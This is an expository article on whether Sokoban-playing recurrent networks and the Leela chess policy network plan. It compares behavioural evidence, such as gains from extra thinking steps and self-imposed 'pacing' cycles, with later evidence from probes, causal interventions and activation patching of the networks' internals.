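# Behavioural signs of planning in game-playing networks, and what their internals later showed

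## What planning means, and the games and networks in which it was looked for

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze until every box is on a target square. In 2019 a team at the AI company DeepMind trained a neural network to play it through reward alone, without a built-in model of the rules or a procedure for trying out moves in advance. The trained network solved more levels when the researchers made it wait for a few moves before acting. A conventional planning program would also benefit from such a pause, because it could examine more sequences of moves. It is harder to say whether the network benefited for the same reason, and the answer depends partly on how one defines planning.

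The same question arises for the neural networks inside AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two programs that play board games at a superhuman level. A behavioural signature is a pattern in what an agent does that is taken as a sign of planning and can be observed without reading the agent's internals. Researchers have since examined the internals of all three kinds of network, so we can now check how well the signatures predicted what was inside.

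### Planning as an effect and planning as a mechanism

Many definitions of planning require an agent to deliberate explicitly, using a model of its environment to consider future situations and choose its actions accordingly. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, DeepMind's paper on Sokoban, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) set that requirement aside. They questioned whether a definition should exclude a deep network that had learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly, just because of how it works inside. They preferred a "behaviourist approach" and measured planning by its effects. An agent that plans should cope with unfamiliar layouts, since it can work out an answer where it has no memorised one. It should learn from fairly little data, on the intuition that the rules of chess are easier to learn than the value of every chess position. It should also make good use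 of extra thinking time.

Anyone can run these tests without examining the network's internals, but each effect could have causes other than planning. Waiting, for example, gives the network extra computation, which might let a fact about one part of the board, such as a wall blocking a corridor, reach the part where it matters. A learned rule of thumb ("don't push boxes towards blocked corridors") would then work better, even though the network represents no sequence of future actions. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give the example of a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. A network could play the same fork because it represents the capture that follows, or because moves with that geometry usually turn out well.

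Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore defined planning by its mechanism. Under their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans (sequences of potential future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They dropped the usual requirement of an explicit world model, a component that predicts what the game will do next, because a model-free agent lacks one by definition. Such an agent learns from reward alone, without a built-in model or search procedure, so to plan it must predict consequences in some other way. The definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, not the use of a model during training to learn better habits.

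The requirement that plans influence action is easy to overlook. A network's internals could contain a readable forecast of its own moves that it doesn't use to choose them, and watching it play would not reveal this.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, drew a finer line. They complained that Guez and colleagues had claimed internal planning without making precise what it means. In the revised version of their paper a plan is simply a sequence of future actions, and a network *causally represents* a plan when two things hold:

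- A simple model, such as logistic regression, can read the future actions from the network's current state with sufficient accuracy.
- Changing that state changes the actions in the way the simple model predicts.

*Search* also requires the network to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the best. A network that sketched a single route for each box and kept correcting it would have a causally represented plan without search. Whether it would meet Bush and colleagues' definition depends on whether correcting a route counts as evaluating it, and researchers have disagreed over whether the Sokoban network searches. For chess, the relevant notion is often *look-ahead*, which is weaker still. It means using represented future moves to choose the present one, possibly along a single line.

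### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right on a grid. Moving into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner can never be moved out, and if the corner is not a target, the level is lost. An early push that looks good can therefore make a level unsolvable long before the failure is apparent. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. His result applies to puzzles of unlimited size, though, and the levels in these studies are small.

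The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez and colleagues generated by computer. Each has four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid whose outer squares are walls, leaving 8×8 squares for play. There are three difficulty sets:

- **Unfiltered.** These levels come straight from the generator, 900,000 for training and 100,000 for testing.
- **Medium.** The team trained a small network whose memory they wiped at every move, then kept freshly generated levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. The set has 450,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels.
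- **Hard.** These are 3,332 levels that a larger network also failed in ten attempts, after training on easier levels until it solved about 85%.

A level's label therefore records which earlier networks failed to solve it, and does not directly measure the length of its solution. This matters for the waiting experiment because the medium set consists of levels that were not solved by a network unable to carry any computation from one move to the next. That makes the set a natural place to look for gains from extra time, but it is not a random sample of levels.

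The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, and earns 10 for finishing. It also loses 0.01 points on every step in the work of Guez and of Bush, and 0.1 in that of Taufeeque. Wasted moves reduce the reward, so training should discourage them unless they bring some benefit. To give the agent time without this penalty, researchers use *thinking steps*, game steps on which the agent sees the same position again and its action is not carried out.

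### The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM

Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its building block, the ConvLSTM, is a recurrent layer, which means it keeps a memory from one step to the next. Learned gates control how much old memory the layer keeps, how much new information it adds and how much it passes on. "Conv" means the memory is arranged as a grid. In the Sokoban networks, each square of the board has its own 32 numbers in each layer, and the layer updates them from that square and its immediate neighbours.

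A DRC(D,N) stacks D of these layers and runs the whole stack N times per move. One run is a *tick*. Most of the research concerns DRC(3,3), with three layers and three ticks, whose update at game step t is

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

Here i_t is the encoded picture of the board, s_t is the content of all the memories after the step, and f is one pass through the three layers. The layers have different weights (learned connection strengths), but each tick reuses the same three layers. With three ticks per step, the network performs nine layers of computation in sequence before every move. Since s_t feeds into the next step, the network can also continue a calculation it began on an earlier move. Five thinking steps add fifteen ticks on an unchanged board.

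Two shortcuts help information travel through the network. The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick. Each layer also receives averages and maxima taken over the whole board, so information from a far corner doesn't have to spread one square at a time. After the last tick, a small conventional network converts the result into move probabilities and an estimate of future reward.

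Guez and colleagues deliberately gave this design no rules for what happens when the player pushes a box and no list of candidate moves. Earlier networks for such tasks had copied the structure of a planning algorithm, such as a search tree, whereas any planning in a DRC has to come from training. The design still favours the task to some extent, since a grid-shaped memory suits a game on a grid.

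The later studies of internals used newly trained DRCs. Bush and colleagues trained theirs on a symbolic 8×8 board for 250 million steps, while Taufeeque and colleagues used 10×10 images and 2 billion steps. Both groups checked that their own networks also gained from thinking steps, so the comparison between behaviour and mechanism does not depend on the 2019 network alone.

### AlphaZero, Leela and the search around the network

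AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It started with only the rules, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, describes its two parts separately. The first is a neural network that takes a position and returns a *policy*, a probability for each move, and a *value*, an estimate of the game's outcome. The second is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), an ordinary program that builds a tree of possible continuations, using the network to guide the search.

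Each round of MCTS starts at the current position s and walks down the tree. At every position it takes the move a with the highest score on a formula that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the probability from the network's policy, N counts visits, the sum runs over all moves b from the position, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as a move collects visits, so the search eventually tries plausible moves that it has neglected. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The network's policy gives the probabilities for the moves from there, and its value estimate updates the averages along the path. After many rounds, the engine plays the move with the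 most visits.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of this recipe with several later enhancements (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*). The search also trains the network. The policy learns to match the share of visits that MCTS gave each move, and the value learns to predict the game's final result (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). *Chessformer* (2026) describes this process as distilling the play of a search-assisted network back into the network itself. In one Leela training run, the search examined 600 nodes per move, and the network had to predict the search's result in a single pass.

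The complete Leela engine plans under any of the definitions above, because its programmers wrote the search. It is an open question whether the policy network plans when the search is switched off and it returns move probabilities for a position in one pass. It may have learned patterns that predict the search's result, or it may compute some future moves internally. Leela's network trained on a planner's choices throughout, which makes it close to the imitator that Guez and colleagues imagined in 2019. The DRC, which played Sokoban, never had a planner to copy, so look-ahead in Leela would be weaker evidence than look-ahead in the DRC that planning can arise from reward alone.

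Jenner and colleagues therefore studied only the policy network, a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes) for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads move information between squares. AlphaZero's network was convolutional, like the DRC's layers but without their memory. Leela normally receives earlier positions along with the current one, but Jenner and colleagues adapted the network to use only the current board. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses their version.

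### Probes, interventions and patching

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues trained one to predict whether the agent would push a box off a given Sokoban square and, if so, whether the next such push would be up, down, left or right. The probe's only input was the 32 activations for that square in one layer. For comparison, they trained a second probe on the raw board. If it had done equally well, the information could have come directly from the board rather than from anything the network computed. Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the network may not use it.

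A *causal intervention* tests for use. Researchers change the activations or weights and see whether behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. Along the short route they added the pattern that the probe associated with "never", and at the start of the long one they added the pattern for the required direction. If the agent then solves the level by the long route, the representation has a role in its choices. They repeated the test with random patterns of similar size, since a big enough disturbance can alter almost any behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues limited the disturbance in another way. For activations h and a probe direction p, they made the smallest change that raises the probe's score h·p to a chosen level α:

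h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

*Activation patching* tests what information a network uses, without a probe. In one puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White must move a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers alter the position slightly at h6 and run the network on both versions. They then copy the activations for a single square, such as h4, from the altered run into the original run and let the network finish. If the probability of the knight move drops, the activations at h4 carried information that the network needed. This result is interesting because h4 matters only two moves later.

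The choice of alteration affects what the test can show. Jenner and colleagues picked alterations that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a smaller, weaker network, to screen out shallow pattern recognition. This helps, but a stronger network's advantage could also come partly from better rules of thumb.

Researchers have also tried to follow the computation itself. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the DRC's weights. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced Leela's layers with approximations whose parts are easier to interpret.

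### The studies by date

In Sokoban, the behavioural work came several years before the work on internals. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a summary that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues published at the research organisation FAR.AI, still called its method "black-box behavioral analysis" and the details of the internal process "mysterious". The probes and interventions appear in the 2025 revision of their paper, so a citation to the 2024 study can refer to either behavioural or internal evidence.

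| Date | Study | Network | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Guez and colleagues | DRC, Sokoban | Behavioural |
| November 2021 | *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* | AlphaZero, chess | Internal |
| June 2024 | Jenner and colleagues | Leela policy network | Internal |
| July 2024 | Taufeeque and colleagues, first version | DRC, Sokoban | Behavioural |
| April 2025 | Bush and colleagues | DRC, Sokoban | Both |
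| May 2025 | Taufeeque and colleagues, revised version | DRC, Sokoban | Both |
| May 2025 | *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* | Leela policy network | Internal |
| June 2025 | Taufeeque and colleagues, *Path Channels* | DRC, Sokoban | Internal |
| August 2025 | Sandmann and colleagues | Leela policy network | Both |
| April 2026 | Lin and colleagues | Leela policy network | Internal |

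## Sokoban agents solve more levels when given extra time to think

Guez and colleagues tested the DRC for planning in three ways, measuring its generalisation, data efficiency and use of extra thinking time, but did not examine its activations. They based their conclusion that the network plans on all three results, though later researchers set out mainly to explain the one about thinking time.

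### Generalisation to new and harder levels

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the unfiltered test levels. Guez and colleagues compared it with several ordinary networks and three whose designs imitate a planning algorithm. The table shows the share of unfiltered test levels each network solved.

| Network | Design | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
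| DRC(3,3) | Grid-shaped memory | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Very deep, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Convolutional, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates futures with a learned model of the game | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) | Memory without a grid | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Arranges its calculations as a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Works out each state's value from its neighbours | 12% | 56% |

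The DRC beat every network with a built-in planning structure, so an agent evidently doesn't need one to play Sokoban well. But the 99% solve rate is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because the DRC(1,1) that the team used to select the medium levels solved about 95% of the unfiltered ones, even without memory between moves. Most of the unfiltered levels therefore need little more computation than a single layer can do in one pass.

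The differences between the networks were clearer under harder conditions. The researchers trained DRCs on levels with four boxes and tested them with up to seven on a grid of the same size. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%, compared with an earlier reported loss of 34% for I2A. A DRC(9,1) trained on medium levels solved 80% of the hard set in under 48 minutes. A tree-search program that used a DRC(1,1) to suggest moves solved 94% but took ten hours.

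### Learning from a limited set of levels

To test data efficiency, Guez and colleagues limited the number of different training levels, although the agent could practise each one many times. They measured the generalisation gap, the difference between the shares of training and test levels that a network solves. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 6.5% for DRC(3,3) and 33.5% for DRC(1,1).

The larger network had the smaller gap, even though it could memorise more. The team found the same pattern in Boxworld, a game about opening coloured boxes with matching keys, and when they trained both networks to copy an expert's moves. However, networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels, perhaps because a small set contains too few easy levels to learn from before the difficult ones.

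A planner should generalise in this way, but so might a deeper network. DRC(3,3) passes the board through nine layers before each move, compared with one for DRC(1,1), and does about three times as much computation. The extra depth could have let it learn better general rules about walls and boxes, which would also carry over to new levels.

### The thinking-time test and what the team inferred from it

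For the third test, the researchers took five DRCs they had trained on unfiltered levels and ran each on the same 5,000 medium levels. For up to ten steps at the start of a level, they replaced the agent's chosen action with a NOOP, which leaves the game unchanged. The network still ran its usual ticks on each of these steps and kept its memory. Its weights stayed fixed and it received no new information from the board, so any improvement had to come from the extra computation.

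The DRCs solved about 5% more levels. A plain LSTM, whose memory is a flat list of numbers rather than a grid, showed no such gain, so having a memory and more time to update it was not enough to produce the improvement.

Guez and colleagues concluded from this result that the DRC had learned a strategy "computed and refined through a series of identical steps", which they called an essential property of a planning algorithm. They went further in their discussion, writing that their results suggest such networks "learn an algorithm for approximate planning that is tailored to the domain". They added that the network "appears to compute its plan dynamically, amortised over many steps", meaning that it spreads the computation over several moves.

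This claim is about the inside of the network, although the paper began by measuring planning only through behaviour. It implies that the DRC has a plan and keeps improving it from tick to tick. The team worded the claim cautiously, and they had not measured a plan or its improvement.

### The 2024 replication

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) on unfiltered levels for 2 billion steps and tested it on 50,000 medium levels. They found the replication "challenging", but their learning curves for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet were compatible with the 2019 ones. The agent solved 76.6% of the medium levels without thinking steps and 81.3% with six. Six thinking steps add 18 ticks, so the board passes through 63 layers before the first real move instead of the usual nine.

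The net gain conceals changes in both directions. With six thinking steps, the agent solved 6.87% of the levels that it had failed without them, measured as a share of all levels, and failed 2.23% that it had solved:

- Gained: 0.0687 × 50,000 ≈ 3,435 levels
- Lost: 0.0223 × 50,000 ≈ 1,115 levels
- Net: 2,320 levels, or 4.64%, which agrees with the 4.7 points once one allows for rounding

The agent had failed about 11,700 levels without thinking steps. With them, it solved roughly 29% of those levels but failed about 3% of the levels it had previously solved. Any change to the network's memory at the start of a level could send the agent along a different path and change some results by accident. Since the agent already solves three levels in four, accidental changes should turn more successes into failures than failures into successes. Here the gains outnumber the losses by about three to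 one, so the extra computation must be useful.

Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in their summary of the work that the success rate rose up to six thinking steps and then levelled off or fell slightly. In the revised paper, the slight drop comes after 16 steps. The team also tested the agent on puzzles from other collections, some of them larger than the training levels. It solved one of these with anywhere from 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more, and it needed 128 to solve another. A conventional search program that keeps the best solution it has found would not lose that solution by running longer.

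The replication measured the 4.7% gain with six thinking steps, but *Path Channels*, the 2025 paper on the DRC's weights, attributes it to feeding the network the first observation ten times. In that paper, Taufeeque and colleagues give the figure while describing the 2019 study, which forced at most ten steps, so they may have combined the two experiments.

### Which mistakes the extra time prevents

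In their replication, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how waiting changed the agent's behaviour as well as its success rate. They recorded the average time at which it placed each of the four boxes on a target, and looked separately at the levels it solved with six thinking steps but not without them.

On those levels, the agent without thinking steps placed its first box about four steps too early, and much earlier than on an average level. After six thinking steps, it took longer to place each of the first three boxes and less time to place the fourth. The researchers took this to mean that the network is greedy by default, pushing a box onto a nearby target to collect the reward and sometimes blocking the way for another box.

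In one example, a level has boxes A, B and C, each with its own target. Without thinking time, the agent first pushed C one square to the right. It then tried to push A to its target and blocked B from reaching its own, which made the level unsolvable. With six thinking steps, it pushed A first, leaving room for B and then C.

The figures for the first three boxes are more informative than the one for the fourth. The researchers selected levels that the agent failed without thinking steps, so it never completed the puzzle in those runs, and its faster finish after thinking is partly a result of that selection. The delay in placing the early boxes does not follow from the selection in the same way, and it suggests that the obvious first push is a mistake in many of the levels the agent solved only with thinking steps.

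Training somewhat favours greedy play. The network is penalised for each step, and the replication's training method also discounts future reward by 3% per step. A 10-point bonus for finishing a level 30 steps from now counts for only 10 × 0.97³⁰ ≈ 4 points. Pushing boxes quickly is often sensible under these rewards, even if it occasionally loses a level.

Extra time also doesn't always help on levels the agent can already solve. In another example, thinking made the agent start with box B and then backtrack to push A, C and D, which took longer than its original solution.

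### Long solutions and large searches

If the network works out a route bit by bit, it should need more time for longer routes. The replication supports this. Taufeeque and colleagues computed an optimal solution for each level and grouped the levels by how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve them. Levels that needed more steps tended to have longer optimal solutions.

They found the optimal solutions with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each position n a score

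f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the number of moves made so far and h is an estimate of the number still needed. For h the team added up the distances from each box to its nearest target, counted in horizontal and vertical squares. A* repeatedly takes the position with the lowest score and *expands* it, which means generating the positions that one more move can reach. The number of positions it expands is a measure of how much searching a level requires.

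This number was at most weakly related to how many thinking steps the DRC needed. The text of the revised paper reports no correlation, while the plot's caption mentions a weak one among the levels that took longest. A level can have a long solution but require little search, for example if the player must push a box down a long corridor with no side turnings. The time the DRC needs apparently depends more on the length of the route than on the number of alternatives A* would have to examine.

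Taufeeque and colleagues cited this as a reason to doubt that the DRC searches, though they stated that conclusion with low confidence. The number of expansions depends heavily on h, and a search with a better estimate could need many expansions on quite different levels. The result therefore makes it unlikely that the DRC runs something close to this version of A*, but it could still use another kind of search.

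The replication also tested DRC(1,1), which solved more levels when given thinking steps, but the levels it needed more steps to solve did not have longer solutions. The researchers attributed this to a limited capacity for planning. An agent can evidently show the main behavioural sign of planning, improvement with extra time, without the link to solution length that makes planning a natural explanation for it.

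### When the gain appears during training

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the network with and without eight thinking steps at many points in training. Most of the gain in success from thinking had appeared by 70 million training steps, less than 4% of the total. On hard levels the gain grew a little more until about 200 million steps and then stabilised, while on medium levels it slowly declined.

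The researchers speculated that the network had learned when to take extra time on its own on medium levels, which would make forced waiting less useful. They later studied one way it might do this, by walking in circles before it pushes a box. At least part of the decline also has a simpler explanation. The table shows success rates without thinking steps for the DRC(3,3) and the ResNet the team trained.

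| Training steps | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | ResNet, unfiltered | DRC(3,3), medium | ResNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 87.8% | 47.9% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 93.1% | 66.6% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 95.4% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 97.9% | 76.6% | 59.4% |

The DRC failed 52% of medium levels at 100 million steps and 23% by the end of training. Extra thinking time can only help on levels the agent would otherwise fail, so it could help on far fewer medium levels later in training. The gain in percentage points could shrink even if the extra time remained just as useful on the levels the agent still failed.

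### Could the extra steps just provide deeper features?

One objection to the planning explanation is that a thinking step may simply make the network deeper, since it adds nine layers of processing on the same board. A deeper network can recognise more complicated features of the current position, such as a box that blocks another box's path, and so choose better moves without a plan.

*On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents can improve significantly by using more computation with the same number of parameters. One would therefore expect a gain from additional ticks with many kinds of useful calculation, including planning.

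The 2019 comparison between stacking and repeating layers also fits the objection. At each move, DRC(9,1) passes the board through nine separate layers, while DRC(3,3) passes it through the same three layers three times. Guez and colleagues found that DRC(9,1) learned more slowly at first on unfiltered levels but ended with similar performance. When they trained both networks on medium levels, DRC(9,1) finished ahead, solving 94% of levels against 91.5%. Evidently, a network with enough separate layers can perform as well without repeating them within a move. But both networks carry memory between moves, so the comparison does not show that a network could do without repeated computation altogether.

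The ResNet allows a more direct comparison because it has no memory and must start afresh on every move. It solved fewer levels than the DRC despite having more than twice as many parameters. To separate overall skill from a special advantage on levels that require foresight, one can compare the two networks at points in training where they did equally well on unfiltered levels. When both solved 95.4% of those, the DRC solved 47.9% of medium levels and the ResNet 50.0%. When both solved 97.9%, the DRC solved 66.6% of medium levels and the ResNet 59.4%.

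At the earlier of these points, extra thinking time already helped the DRC almost as much as it ever would, yet without forced waiting the DRC did no better on medium levels than an equally skilled network with no memory. The evidence that it handles difficult levels in a distinctive way is therefore mixed at best. The comparison also can't show that either network lacks a plan, since a deep network could in principle compute one from scratch on every move.

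Several other results are compatible with both explanations. The plain LSTM doesn't improve when given extra time, which shows that the kind of memory matters, but a grid-shaped memory would help a network extract features of a board as well as plan on it. Longer solutions could require more steps because the network is extending a route, or because information about distant squares has to pass along winding corridors. Distance alone probably doesn't explain the extra steps, since each layer can pass information to neighbouring squares and nine layers are enough to cross the 8×8 playing area.

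The change in greedy errors comes closest to being evidence of planning. With extra time, the agent reorders its early pushes in a way that helps only several moves later, as a planner should. But a network could also learn to recognise positions where an early push tends to block another box, and extra computation might make it better at recognising them. Distinguishing these explanations by behaviour alone would require levels where the two predict different moves, and the thinking-time experiments were not designed around such levels.

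In the replication, Taufeeque and colleagues tested the limits of extra thinking time on zigzag levels, where the strategy is straightforward but the agent must push boxes through a long series of lanes. They replaced the network's final layers with a simpler readout so that it could run on boards of other sizes. The network solved every such level up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 upwards, no matter how many thinking steps it had. On the larger boards it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the complete route. A search that could continue for as long as necessary would eventually find it. The DRC's use of extra time therefore does not scale without limit, although the altered readout may have contributed to the failures.

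*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) suggests that depth and planning may not be competing explanations here. It compares Sokoban agents with different numbers of layers, with and without a connection that carries information from one game step to the next, while keeping the computation per step about equal. The agents with the connection performed better in every setting. A four-layer agent began with more complete plans than a two-layer one, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few steps. Extra time did substitute for extra layers, as the objection says, and it helped the agent produce a plan.

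The behavioural studies of the DRC could not show whether its plan improved with extra thinking time, because they had not read the plan from inside the network. Bush and colleagues later did this with probes and showed that the plan in the DRC's activations becomes more accurate during thinking steps.

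## Sokoban agents walk in circles before committing to a move

While replicating the waiting experiments, in which researchers imposed a delay, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes delayed on its own. On some levels it walked away from a square and came back to it before touching any box, which incurred a penalty for every step and left the puzzle unchanged. The team called this *pacing*, and in July 2024 they proposed that training had favoured it because the extra moves give the network more time to compute. They had no probes or interventions at that point, so their first tests all examined the agent's behaviour.

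### What counts as pacing

A *cycle* is a sequence of steps that returns the player and all the boxes to where they started. Pacing is a cycle in which the player touches no box. In one medium level, the agent walks to a square, goes up to a target, comes down to another square, and then goes up and down once more before it starts pushing boxes. When the researchers give it six thinking steps first, it walks straight to the first box and finishes the level in fewer moves. In their announcement, the researchers described the agent as pacing around as if "buying time".

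Walking in a circle can change only the network's memory. The whole board is visible from the start, so the agent learns nothing new about it by moving, and every piece ends up where it began. An agent without memory that always played its most probable move would never leave a cycle, because the same board would produce the same move each time. So if the DRC plays that way and makes a different move when it returns to a state, a change in its memory must have affected its choice. We can't tell from this whether the change improved a plan.

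The agent in this study has only four actions, one for each direction. The agent that Bush and colleagues trained has a fifth, which is not to move, and Guez and colleagues also count five actions in Sokoban. An agent that can stay still could wait without walking, so pacing in the strict sense may occur only in agents that can't.

Once the DRC has made a level unsolvable, it moves in cycles until the time limit, which is 120 steps in the evaluations. This cycling is not pacing, since it has nothing to do with preparing a solution. A level lost at step 20 could contribute a hundred steps of it.

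The team recorded 13,702 cycles on the medium levels, after merging any that overlapped, but this count probably leaves out nearly all of these late cycles. The agent fails about 11,700 of the 50,000 medium levels, so if the count included one final cycle from each failure, late cycles would make up most of the total. Instead, most of the recorded cycles start within the first five steps of a level.

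### Thinking steps replace most of the cycles

The early timing of the circling is fairly weak evidence for the team's hypothesis. A bad first push can make a level unsolvable, so extra computation should be most valuable before the agent has pushed anything. But a network that simply hadn't settled on a route would also wander most at the start.

The researchers also gave the agent extra time to compute before its first move. If it paces to gain computation, this should make it pace less. Adding six thinking steps before each level removed about 75% of the cycles in the level's first five steps.

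For DRC(1,1), extra thinking steps removed about 60% of the early cycles. The researchers took the lower figure to mean that more of the small network's cycles are accidental. Another possible reason is that the small network still needed more time, since each thinking step gives it only a ninth as much sequential computation as the larger one.

In a more precise test, the researchers intervened just as the agent was about to begin a cycle, replacing the cycle's N steps with N thinking steps. This left the agent in the same position with the same amount of extra computation, but without the walk. The thinking steps prevented the cycle in 82% of cases, according to the 2024 announcement. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then played at least 30 moves identical to those it had originally made after the cycle. The median solution on the unfiltered training levels is also 30 moves long.

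This is the most convincing of the early tests because it shows that thinking time alone can usually replace walking in circles. It would be stronger if it also tried giving the agent fewer thinking steps than there were in the cycle they replaced. If three thinking steps replaced a six-step cycle just as well, the agent would not have needed all the time it spent circling.

*Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*, a 2024 workshop paper by Garriga-Alonso et al., says the results "suggest" that the network learns to take time to think. The team's announcement makes a stronger claim, that the 82% figure "confirms that the network uses these cycles to formulate a plan". The evidence at that stage didn't support this, because the tests measured how the agent moved, not what the network did with the time. The team later read the plan from the network's activations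 and found that the plan improved faster during cycles than at comparable moments outside them.

### Gaining time or changing course

A cycle could also happen because the agent sets off too early. In the revised version of their paper, Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level they built with one box and two equally good routes. The agent walks three steps right, returns to its starting square and goes left. This six-step cycle looks more like a change of course than a way of gaining time.

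The thinking-step tests can't easily distinguish these two explanations. If the network has time to settle on a route before its first move, it no longer needs to turn back, so thinking steps would remove both kinds of cycle. Under both explanations, the network needed more computation than it had. They differ on whether training favoured the walk because it provides that computation, or the walk is just a result of moving too soon.

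The team later trained new DRC(3,3) networks for 800 million steps with an explicit NOOP action, which let the agent stand still. The penalty for a move was still 0.1 points, while the penalty for a NOOP was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, with three networks trained at each value. If the agent paces to gain time, it should switch to NOOPs as their penalty shrinks. The researchers also predicted that the total number of steps spent in cycles, counting NOOPs, would stay the same, because every wasted step still carries a penalty.

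The results largely matched the prediction. The agents used more NOOPs when the penalty for them was lower, while the total number of cycle steps decreased only slightly. The team excluded cycles after the agent placed its last box, so that levels it had no hope of solving would not distort the totals. Agents still walked in some cycles even when standing still was penalised less, and the researchers concluded that a small fraction of cycles are accidental. These may include changes of course like the one on the two-route level.

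The constant total is a little surprising, because one might expect an agent to wait longer when the penalty for waiting is halved. It makes sense if the first few steps of extra computation provide most of the benefit. The thinking-time results suggest that they do, since the success rate stopped rising after about six steps.

The experiment shows that these networks can learn to wait, and that they wait more when the penalty for waiting is smaller. It is less direct evidence about the original agent, which never had the option. Performance also suffered, though the team describes it as similar across the networks. The share of medium levels solved ranged from 70% down to 60%. Going by the original agent's progress in training, 70% is about what one would expect after 800 million steps, and 60% is clearly worse. A fall of ten points is also about twice the gain from six thinking steps.

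Part of the reason might be that a low NOOP penalty gives the agent less to lose by giving up. At the lowest penalty, it loses 5 points by standing still for 100 steps, compared with 10 by walking about. The agents that switched from pacing to NOOPs did not solve more levels as a result.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Pacing looks wasteful, but it can increase the agent's total reward. At 0.1 points per step, a six-step cycle costs 0.6 points, and finishing a level earns a bonus of 10. If p is the chance of finishing without the pause and q the chance with it, the pause pays when

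10q − 0.6 > 10p, or q − p > 0.06

So the cycle has to raise the chance of finishing by more than 6 percentage points. This estimate leaves out discounting, the rewards for individual boxes and the step penalties that the agent avoids by finishing before the time limit.

Guez and colleagues report a penalty of 0.01, which would make the threshold only 0.6 percentage points. But they also say they follow the reward scheme of *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced I2A and used a penalty of 0.1. They may have changed the value deliberately, or one of the figures may be a misprint.

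Discounting also reduces the agent's return, whatever the size of the penalty. At 3% per step, a six-step delay multiplies the value of every later reward by 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83. The table gives the reductions for pauses of different lengths. The lengths are all even because a walk on a grid can only return to its starting square after an even number of moves.

| Length of cycle | Extra ticks | Gain needed at 0.1 per step | Gain needed at 0.01 per step | Value of the bonus lost to discounting |
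|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 6 | 2 points | 0.2 points | 6% |
| 6 steps | 18 | 6 points | 0.6 points | 17% |
| 10 steps | 30 | 10 points | 1 point | 26% |

With discounting, a six-step pause is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of finishing the level by about a fifth, for example from 50% to 60%. Step penalties barely change this threshold for a level that takes 30 moves.

The agent therefore can't gain from pausing on every level. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7 points on average, which is below even the undiscounted threshold. On the unfiltered levels, where the agent trained, it already solves 99.3%, so a pause could add at most 0.7 points. Pacing helps overall only if the agent does it mainly on levels where the extra time makes a large difference. The number of cycles is compatible with this, since at most about 27% of the medium levels contain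 one if the 13,702 cycles come from all 50,000 of them.

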